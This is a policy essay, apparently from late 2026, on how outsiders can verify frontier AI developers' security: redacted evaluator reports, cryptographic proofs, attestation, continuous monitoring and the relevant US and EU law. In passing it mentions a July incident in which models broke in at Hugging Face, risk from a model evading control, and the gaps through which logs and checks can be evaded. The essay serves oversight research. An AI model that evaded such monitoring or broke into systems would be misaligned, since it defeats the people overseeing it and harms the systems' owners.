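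Vetting also lets the developer keep out assessors it finds inconvenient. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing teams and can choose which staff they talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. That is a real concession, but the company then knows whom they asked for. A developer may have legitimate reasons to reject someone with ties to a rival or a foreign intelligence service, but it could give those reasons to a neutral party, who would decide.

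### Split reports and classified review

A split report gives the developer all the detail and the public a summary. Brundage and colleagues would send the full version to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and have the auditor attest that the public summary is fair. This deals with the third premise well, but whether it deals with the fourth depends on who controls the summary.

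In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations could not independently disclose that it had done so. A reader of such a summary can't tell whether the assessors found nothing on a subject or the company removed what they found.

Later agreements are better on this point. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's less trusted evaluators have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish at all.

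Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI fall in between. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. In a security audit, this rule would weaken interviews considerably. A technician's remark about phones could start an investigation, but the assessor couldn't include it in the report unless the developer attested to it or the assessor confirmed it independently.

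Classified review extends the split report to readers with security clearances. Cleared officials can compare the defences with what intelligence agencies know about attackers, which no private assessor can do. The public learns little more than that a review took place, and clearance rules would exclude many specialists who are not citizens. Classified review suits a government deciding whether to rely on a developer, but is of little use to an insurer or a customer.

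### Proof without disclosure

Cryptographers challenge the first premise by trying to prove a claim without revealing the facts behind it, mainly with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to one version of a file without showing the contents. It then runs a program to produce a proof that the file has a stated property. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which concerns gaps in the assumptions behind such certificates, gives the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer wants to keep the model secret, but an auditor wants to know whether it is accurate on data the auditor chooses.

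Researchers have demonstrated this on small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) timed proofs about single decisions by models that work on tables of data. Producing a proof took less than a second, and checking it took between 135 and 327 milliseconds. An auditor could check the same proof again months later. But the method was still several orders of magnitude slower than running the model.

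Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because training takes a long time, often involves randomness and requires far more computation. A system called ZKAudit can do it for some models. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers an auditor's questions about the data or weights with further proofs. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that ZKAudit supports MobileNet v2, an image-recognition model, and some recommendation models. MobileNet v2 has roughly 3.5 million weights, so a model with a trillion weights is almost 300,000 times as large.

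Proving only a random selection of training steps takes less computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that do this. Checking 300 steps would have about a 95% chance of detecting a saboteur who altered 1% of all training steps, but only a 0.03% chance if the saboteur altered one step in a million.

Secure hardware is closer to practical use. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. It lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the tests. It can also issue a signed statement of what software it is running, known as remote attestation, which could support continuous checks. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried this kind of testing on Nvidia H100 chips with software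 called PySyft, though only with small systems that were not in production. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar commercial system, in which Microsoft runs language models in protected virtual machines and lets outsiders verify which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. An auditor who relies on this hardware has to trust the chip's maker, and the SL5 draft notes that chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

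All these demonstrations concern models and data, while a security audit mostly concerns the environment around them. Zero-knowledge proofs might still work for some security claims. A developer could commit to its log of weight releases and prove that every entry carries signatures from two different people, without naming the signers. That should take far less computation than proving a training run. But the proof would still be valid even if an engineer had copied a checkpoint without logging it. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and propose rewards for whistleblowers as one low-tech answer. For now, cryptography can spare an assessor from reading some sensitive records, but someone still has to look for unlogged copies.

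### How much to publish

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything because some relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It would rather give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also endorses public reporting as a way to show how developers manage risks. In negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting carried by NDTV.

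Evaluators mostly accept that some evidence must stay secret, but they insist on being able to describe the limits of their own work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency". METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Brundage and colleagues would give the public at least a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. They also say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

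Critics object more to the company's control over what is kept secret than to secrecy itself. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangements are voluntary. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of assessors, but says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September.

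For security, the critics' position seems right, and a developer can accept it without losing much. Outsiders need to know the scope, the criteria, the assurance level, the number of exceptions and whether the assessor retested the repairs. In the OpenAI pilot, for example, METR and Redwood said that they had not verified the company's fixes. Outsiders don't need alarm thresholds, guard rotas, the names of people with access or the location of an unfixed flaw. The report should also give the general subject of each redaction and say whether the assessor agreed to it. An insurer who reads "We could not examine the backup system" knows to ask about backups, while a thief learns very little that he wouldn't have guessed.

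## How long a certificate stays true

The fourth premise is that an assessment's result stays true long enough for someone to rely on it. Even an assessor with excellent access learns only what an environment was like during the assessment. A customer may read the result eleven months later, after the developer has opened another data centre and replaced many of the people on its access lists.

An assessor checking a limit on how fast data can leave a cluster could claim that the limit was in place on 1 March, that it worked from March to August, or that it is working now. A SOC 2 Type I report supports the first claim, and a Type II report supports the second. The third requires continuous monitoring, in which people or programs keep repeating the check.

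A Type II report can miss failures even within its own period, because the auditor checks only samples. Suppose the two-person rule for releasing weights failed for one week in a year, and the auditor picks 25 of the year's releases at random. If the releases were spread evenly, there is a 62% chance that none of the 25 comes from the bad week. The report also doesn't cover anything that happens after its period ends. The period of OpenAI's latest report ended on 30 June 2026, so even if the report had covered the research systems, it would not have covered the models' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

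The meaning of "continuous" also varies. In SP 800-53, as FedRAMP reproduces it, the control on continuous monitoring leaves blank how often an organisation monitors its systems and how often it assesses its controls. A reader who sees the word in a report should ask what interval it refers to.

### The ISO cycle

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit within twelve months of granting it, and again the following year. In these audits, the auditor reviews the company's internal audits, complaints, recent changes and fixes for earlier faults, and samples the rest of the management system. Before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole system and decides whether to renew.

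Between visits, the company has to tell the certifier about major changes. The certifier can make an extra visit at short notice, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

This schedule suits a management system, which changes slowly. A company that reviewed its risks competently in March will probably still do so in October. But an administrator can remove a traffic limit in seconds with a single command.

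### What changes between audits

Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", which fit poorly with continuous learning, frequent model updates and distributed storage. They call for automated, real-time logging wherever data is handled. They are writing about data and compliance, but their point applies at least as well to machines and accounts.

A developer that opens a new cluster a month after its annual audit may run it for eleven months before an auditor sees it. The old cluster changes too. If hardware failures required one replacement part an hour, it would receive 8,760 new parts a year, many with their own firmware. Each model update puts new copies of weights on servers and may bring in new evaluators. Researchers also change their tools constantly. Guo and Tomlinson warn that companies often adopt AI hardware and software faster than anyone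 can develop security procedures for them.

A list of accounts goes out of date fastest when AI agents have accounts. If an agent receives a credential for a ten-minute task in June, the credential won't appear on the list that an auditor examines in September. A Type II auditor could find it by sampling from a log of every account created during the year, but only if the developer logs agents' accounts.

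An environment would become less secure even if it never changed. Guo and Tomlinson cite measurements showing that attackers now exploit newly published software flaws much sooner than in 2018. An update schedule that was adequate at the last audit may therefore be too slow by the next.

### How long a lapse lasts

If a control lapses between two checks, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, it will stay broken for half the interval on average. That is six months with yearly checks and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

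This assumes that the next check finds the fault. If each check has an independent chance *m* of missing it, and the checks are an interval *T* apart, the average time until someone notices is

T × (1/2 + m / (1 − m))

The second term in the brackets is the average number of checks that miss the fault before one finds it.

| Interval between checks | No check misses the fault | 30% of checks miss it | 50% of checks miss it |
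|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| Three months | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4.5 months |
| Three days | 1.5 days | 2.8 days | 4.5 days |

More frequent checks help a great deal if their misses are independent, but often they aren't. A program that tests only 13 of a cluster's 14 outbound connections will miss a fault in the fourteenth every time it runs, so *m* is 1 and the fault lasts until somebody finds it by other means. A yearly visit from a person who might notice the fourteenth cable would be more likely to catch the fault.

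The more controls a certificate covers, the more likely it is to become false. For example, if it covers 100 controls and each has an independent 2% chance of lapsing during the year, the chance that all 100 hold all year is 13%. In that case, a statement that the environment "meets all requirements" is probably false by the time the auditor returns, although most of the lapses may be minor.

### Automated evidence in FedRAMP 20x

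FedRAMP's newer method, 20x, relies on checks that providers build into their own systems. Under 20x, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires a Class B provider to check its machines at least every seven days, and a Class C provider at least every three. The older Rev5 method requires a Class C provider to check its machines at least once a month. Both methods require checks at least every three months for anything that isn't a machine.

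The checks have two parts, which FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) illustrates with a firewall. A provider first verifies that the firewall has rules to block certain traffic, then validates that it is blocking that traffic. For a limit on outbound data, a program could read the setting at every exit, then send a test file through and time the transfer. The next run would reveal any limit that somebody had raised and not restored. A provider must treat a failure of the checking process as a vulnerability, so it can't ignore a program that has silently stopped.

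Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), the provider sends agencies a quarterly summary of major changes, incidents and the weaknesses it has decided to accept, so agencies don't have to see every result. An independent assessor also examines all the indicators of a Class C service once a year.

Under FedRAMP's own intervals, the resulting package can contain three-day-old information about a machine and three-month-old information about a procedure, so FedRAMP overstates when it says the package "always accurately reflects the service's current status". Flaws can also remain after they are found. For Class C, FedRAMP recommends at least reducing the most dangerous flaws within two days of evaluating them, but allows up to 192 days for some of the mildest.

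The method is also new, so there is little evidence yet about whether frequent checks lead to fewer break-ins. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the programme received 26 complete applications in its first pilot and had time to review 13. FedRAMP opened the full process to Classes B and C on 31 August 2026. The new checking rules bind providers from 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. In October, FedRAMP was still consulting on a pilot for Class D, which covers the highest-stakes systems.

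An automated check compares a system with the provider's policy, but the policy may be wrong. If the policy gives 3,000 people access to the weights, a program that checks for exactly those 3,000 will report success every three days. The program also can't detect whether a manager reads the requests she approves, or whether an engineer is photographing his screen.

### Tamper-evident logs

To learn what happened last month, an assessor needs records and some assurance that nobody has edited them, because checking current settings doesn't show it.

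In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If an administrator deletes the record of her copying a checkpoint, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. She could hide this by recalculating every later hash, so the developer also sends the newest hash to an outsider, such as the assessor, every hour. A rewritten log would not match the hashes the assessor already holds. At 32 bytes each, a year of hourly hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes and reveals nothing useful about the entries. The administrator can still alter entries made since the last hash was sent, which cover at most an hour.

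Such a log would suit the chain-of-custody records that Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep, which trace training data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. After an attack on the data, investigators could use the records to work out which checkpoints to discard. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that keeping these records without slowing the computation is a significant engineering challenge.

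The hashes show that nobody changed the entries, but not that the entries were true or complete. Copying a checkpoint through an unlogged backup system would leave no entry, and a theft approved by two conspiring employees would look like any other release.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, an assessor can check from a distance which software a machine has loaded. The process starts from a hardware root of trust, the component that nobody can alter:

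1. When the server starts, the root of trust calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before that firmware runs. The firmware then does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the operating system.
2. A security chip records the hashes in a form that software can add to but can't rewrite until the machine restarts.
3. The assessor's system sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs that number and the recorded hashes with a key that never leaves the chip.
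5. The assessor's system checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.

A program can repeat the last three steps on thousands of servers every hour. A developer can also set its key server to withhold the weights' decryption key from any machine that fails, so the check prevents harm as well as reporting it. This is a strong defence against altered firmware.

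The hashes describe what the machine loaded, so they may not change when an attacker exploits a flaw in approved software while it is running. The result doesn't cover components that take no part in attestation, which may include the accelerators or the management controller. It also doesn't cover a forgotten server with an old checkpoint on its disk, because nobody sends that server a request.

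Checking servers against an approved configuration also doesn't detect flawed policies or misuse by people with access. If the approved configuration let every researcher read the checkpoint store, every server would pass even while an employee used that access to steal a model.

### Events that should reopen a certificate

Some events make a certificate unreliable even if it is recent. A new site has doors, guards and network links that no assessor has examined. A more capable model can make the requirements inadequate even if nothing in the environment changes, because stronger attackers have a reason to steal the model. A breach shows that a control failed or that the requirements omitted a necessary one.

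FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires a new assessment when a significant change moves a service to another certification class. Providers classify other significant changes as routine, transformative or, if they are neither, adaptive. Under an earlier version of the rules, *Significant Change Notifications*, providers gave no formal notice of routine changes and reported adaptive ones within ten business days of finishing them. They were advised to bring in an outside assessor for transformative changes.

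A scheme for AI environments could use the same idea with its own list of events.

| Event | What the assessor examines again | How the event could go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| New site or cluster | The scope, the premises and the links to existing systems | The developer calls it an extension of an old site |
| More capable model | Whether the requirements still suit the likely attackers | Tests underestimate the model or come too late |
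| Breach | The control that failed and every system the intruder could reach | Nobody notices it |
| Wider access for agents | Credentials, approvals and new connections between systems | Teams grant the access a little at a time |

A breach-reporting rule for AI developers should cover weights, research systems and harm to outsiders as well as customer data. FedRAMP requires providers to report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. By OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face incident affected no customer data, so FedRAMP's rule would apparently not have covered it. The rule for AI developers also needs deadlines. FedRAMP used to require a report within an hour for every security incident, but Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the deadline now depends on the service's class and the incident's severity. This seems sensible, because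 an assessor who hears about every trivial fault within an hour may overlook a serious one.

Reassessment after an event can be limited to what changed, which saves money. In 2025 FedRAMP proposed follow-on assessments that covered only the significant changes since the previous assessment. But several small changes can together open an attack route that none of them opens alone. An assessor who looks at a new backup link in March and a new group of administrators in June may never consider what those administrators could do with that link. Periodic full assessments are therefore still necessary.

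Readers also need to know when a certificate's status has changed. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has had an "In Remediation" status for certified services, and each product's page logs its certification history. An AI certificate should have a similar page, because a document that expires in 2029 will look the same after the certifier suspends it.

### The bias towards what software can check

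Software can easily confirm that a disk is encrypted or that a former employee's account is closed, but not whether guards challenge strangers or whether the scope leaves out a system that matters. A sceptic can therefore argue that continuous checking favours whatever is easy to automate, and that passing these checks gives false comfort about everything else. FedRAMP's rules partly support this worry. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that the second 20x pilot required automated validation of at least 70% of the indicators. That quota gives providers a reason to interpret an indicator in whatever way a program can test.

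Yearly audits have a similar bias, since auditors with limited time prefer documents that are easy to examine. Automation can free some of their time. An assessor who no longer needs to check samples of closed accounts can interview the night shift, search for unlisted exits or hire people to attempt a theft.

Assessors can also examine the provider's checks. FedRAMP's pilot rules, *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required them to test whether the provider's automated and human checks were effective, complete, and covered every system in scope. Assessors could not rely on screenshots, except to judge the process that produced them. For an AI cluster, the assessor could have an engineer lift the traffic limit on one network exit without warning the security team, then measure how long the automated check takes to report the change.

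The reply depends on assessors using the time they save to examine people and policy. A developer would probably prefer a cheaper assessment, and an assessor competing for its business may offer one. A scheme for AI environments should therefore set a minimum number of days that assessors must spend on site each year, however much routine checking the developer has automated.

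## Who has the authority to check

A scheme can set a minimum number of days on site only if somebody can make developers accept it. Most outside checks on frontier developers so far, including the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI, happened because the developer agreed. Legislators and officials in several countries now want to make some checks compulsory, and they divide the necessary authority in very different ways.

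The authority to check has four parts: the power to set requirements, to demand evidence, to approve assessors and to impose consequences. Suppose a government wants every copy of a model's weights to appear in an inventory. A legislature or agency has to write that rule. Somebody needs a legal right to inspect the storage, because a developer with unlisted copies might otherwise refuse. If private firms do the inspections, somebody has to decide which firms are qualified. A developer that fails has to lose something, such as money, a contract or the right to sell its model.

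An agency that sets security requirements has to take developers' word that they comply unless it can also demand evidence. If it can demand evidence but has set no requirements, it may discover that any employee can copy the weights and have no rule to cite when it tells the developer to stop allowing this. CMMC combines all four powers for defence contractors, at least on paper, but no law yet does so for AI developers in general.

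### The European Union's duty of adequate security

The EU comes closest to having this authority. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the duty covers the data centre, and a certificate for an API product would not satisfy it. But the Act mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market, so a model a developer keeps for its own research may fall outside it.

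"Adequate" is as vague as ETSI's "proportionate". A code of practice that independent experts completed for the European Commission in July 2025 makes it more specific. A company that signs the code has to state a security goal naming the attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It then adopts the measures the code lists or others that achieve the same objectives. One listed measure is a secure register of the devices and locations that store weights, which an assessor could test in much the same way as an inventory. The code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from it.

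Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused in 2025, but the EU AI Act still binds it, so it has to show by other means that its security is adequate.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it issued binding requests for information that month. It can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and order changes. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a false answer to a request.

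The Commission's power to demand evidence is weaker for buildings than for models. The Act's provision on evaluations gives the Commission access to a model through programming interfaces or source code, but doesn't mention entering a data centre. The Commission could ask for a developer's register of weights, but it would struggle to compare the register with what is in storage.

The Act also doesn't create a security certificate. The EU's Cybersecurity Act does, but only for things like products, services and processes. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision that would also allow schemes to certify an organisation's overall security, or "cyber posture". A scheme for AI developers would fit this description well, but someone would still have to write its requirements, and developers could ignore it unless another law or a large customer required the certificate.

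### Defence contracts and section 1513

The United States has so far put binding security requirements for AI into procurement. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of War to write a physical and cyber security framework for the AI it acquires. The department must then amend its procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The provision became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual act that authorises defence spending.

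Its definition of what contractors must protect includes model weights, source code, training methods, training data and the software for evaluating a model's trustworthiness. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, so it could cover both the research cluster and the cloud host, which product certificates tend to miss. The framework also has to address insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, theft and tampering. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military operations.

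The act also requires the department to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. This is sensible in principle, but developers' lobbyists can use it to argue against almost any strict control.

The framework must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's 800 series and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. Building on CMMC would mean the department didn't have to create a new system of assessors. But the department has suspended CMMC's outside assessments for most contractors, so an AI developer might only have to assess itself.

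*CMMC for AI* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. The section required only an update to Congress by 16 June 2026, and no update appears to be public. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and took effect almost six years later. At the same pace, contractors would not have to meet the AI requirements until late 2031.

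Section 1513 also covers only companies that do business with the department. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A developer with no defence contract would have no obligations under Section 1513, even if its models were foreign spies' top target.

Section 6601 of the same act addresses theft by foreign states more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it requires the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states. The NSA probably knows more than any private assessor about how such attackers work. But section 6601 calls for guidance, which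 developers can't pass or fail, and section 1512, on security policy, covers AI that the department itself uses.

### The FRONTIER Act and competing proposals

The US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a general federal law. The bill would give the Department of Commerce authority over developers of the largest models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced it in the House on 23 July. A new under secretary for AI security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Large developers would have to publish and follow such a framework.

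Each framework would have to explain how the developer uses cybersecurity to protect nonpublic weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", which covers tampering as well as theft. The framework would apply to every frontier model and would also have to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Covering internal use is better than waiting until release, but the cybersecurity passage is narrower than section 1513 because it doesn't mention training methods or source code.

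The bill provides for two kinds of outside check, which largely match Homewood and colleagues' distinction between compliance and adequacy reviews. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. For very large developers, a verification organisation licensed by Commerce would also assess whether the framework and practices were adequate. A developer could pass the yearly audit by promising little in its framework, although it would still have to meet the federal minimum. The adequacy assessment is therefore more useful to an outsider worried about theft.

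Commerce would have real control over the licensed verifiers. To get a licence, an applicant would submit its methods, and Commerce would have to find them adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Commerce would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to make.

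The standard that verifiers would apply is harder to use for security. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, and poor security creates a 1% chance of a theft that leads to $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a verifier could find the security acceptable even if a $20 million repair would remove the danger. Commerce could prevent this by requiring specific security controls, and it probably should.

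The bill's definition of covered developers also leaves a gap. A large developer is one that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Commerce can raise these amounts but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, a small company could hold a model as dangerous as today's best without having to publish a framework.

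Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the current Congress ends in January without passing it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November but that the shape of AI legislation is still unclear. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) found no consensus on which ideas might end up in a final law or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

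Anthropic has offered lawmakers a competing draft. According to the Politico report that Reuters cites, evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind the draft lists would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other part of the executive branch could suspend it. Anthropic has an interest in that last rule, since the administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Still, giving the decision to a judge is a good protection against arbitrary refusals, because the government would have to produce evidence.

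The draft would do less to protect model weights. The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Letting every employee access stored checkpoints would rarely meet that test before someone stole one. Reuters quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

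The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give nearly all of the authority to the federal government. NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies would publish hazard levels and matching safeguards within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. Of all the American proposals, this comes closest to an examination of the development environment. The government would not have to license private assessors, but it would have to compete with developers to hire people who understand training clusters. The penalties for concealing serious risks appear in the proposal's part on AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, so it is less clear what would happen to a purely commercial developer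 that failed an examination.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer chooses the measures, so it must explain its security but does not have to reach a fixed level. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design suitable practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims.

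The law gives the state limited means of verification. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, employees who raise concerns have some protection, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The state doesn't send inspectors to clusters. It also might not hear about a theft of weights, because the law counts one as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition, which makes it clearly better for finding out whether a developer's defences have failed.

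New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly outside audits from 2028, which would give the state's regulators evidence from someone other than the developer. If the auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, their reports won't show whether that framework is adequate.

Two California bills deal with the people who do the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that private bodies designated by the attorney general certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, so the bill would have rewarded them for passing instead of penalising them for failing. This could have attracted many applicants, but developers would also have benefited from a lenient certifier, to the detriment of anyone their models injured. AB 1405 proposed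 that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. It left the requirements and the duty to have an audit to other laws.

| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Does it demand security? | Does it demand an outside audit? | Does it lead to a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, at an "adequate" level | No regular security audit; the Commission can demand information | No |
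| Section 1513 | In force, but no published contractor requirements found | Yes, once the framework exists | Depends on how the department extends CMMC | Possibly a CMMC status |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, for nonpublic weights | Yes, every year | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer must describe its protection of unreleased weights and keep to it | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Effective from January 2027 | Similar to California | No | No |
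| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Similar to California | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Left to the private certifiers | Yes, for developers that apply | Yes |
| California AB 1405 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | No | No, but auditors must enrol | No |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills with foreign rules and found four recurring measures: a safety framework that includes security measures, publication of that framework, an assessment of a model's dangers, and steps to reduce those dangers. Legislators have therefore mostly asked developers for documents about security. A developer with a good certificate could use it as evidence for those documents, but almost none of these laws gives developers a reason to get one.

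Congress might replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set a strong minimum that states could exceed. They also asked that government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards, and that audits be mandatory and independent. Uniform rules would spare developers from preparing several versions of the same evidence. But if a weak federal law replaced the Illinois audits before they began, outsiders would lose one of the few mandatory checks they have been promised.

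### What the federal review examines

The federal government already examines some frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, a developer can work with the government to find out whether its model is a "covered frontier model", one with advanced abilities in cyber operations. If so, the developer can give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licence or permit for releasing models.

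This review measures how well the model can attack computer systems, not how well the developer protects the model, so a favourable result is no evidence that the weights are hard to steal. The order does require protections, including against insiders, for models that developers submit. This requirement matters because any copy of the weights in a government laboratory would be another copy to guard, but it does not cover the cluster the model came from.

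The result could still help a security assessor, since a model with strong cyber abilities needs better protection than a weak one. But it would arrive late, because the review happens only shortly before release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the director of the NSA both set the classified standard and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the NSA's test is badly designed, nobody outside the agency has the authority and expertise to notice. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while agencies with security clearances keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure premises and technical staff. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but the federation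 thinks existing contracts would keep the cost manageable.

The same arrangement would suit a classified review of a developer's security, with one body examining the defences and another deciding whether the developer had passed.

### Approval without published criteria

The review may be less voluntary in practice than the order says. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. The government also buys a lot of software and funds research, so a developer that refuses a request may lose sales or funding.

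Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that developers now need the government's agreement to release a frontier model. He says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Until a standard exists that could satisfy officials, he expects them to answer "no" to every request.

The argument is plausible because an official who approves a model under a published standard can point to the standard if something goes wrong. Without one, the approval is the official's personal judgement, and refusing is much safer for the official's career. Officials can also easily overlook what refusal costs developers. Ball notes that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a three-week delay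 uses up about a sixth of it.

But his prediction was too strong. Officials changed their minds, and Anthropic's suspension ended after nearly three weeks, even though no standard had become public. The White House says it finished its framework on time, so officials may now have private criteria. Developers still can't tell beforehand what would lead to approval or how long it would take.

That problem is worse for an environment's security than for a model's behaviour. A developer might change a model's safeguards within weeks of a refusal, but it can't quickly rebuild a data centre, replace its accelerators or vet its staff again. Keeping security requirements secret would therefore punish developers for not building something they didn't know was required.

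There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. Campus Technology acknowledges that detailed tests of offensive cyber ability could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. A column in Semafor adds that the review's real use may be to give the government an early look at new capabilities, for attack as well as defence, and any state would want to keep that private. The column also suggests there may be little to reveal yet, because the science of testing these models is so young.

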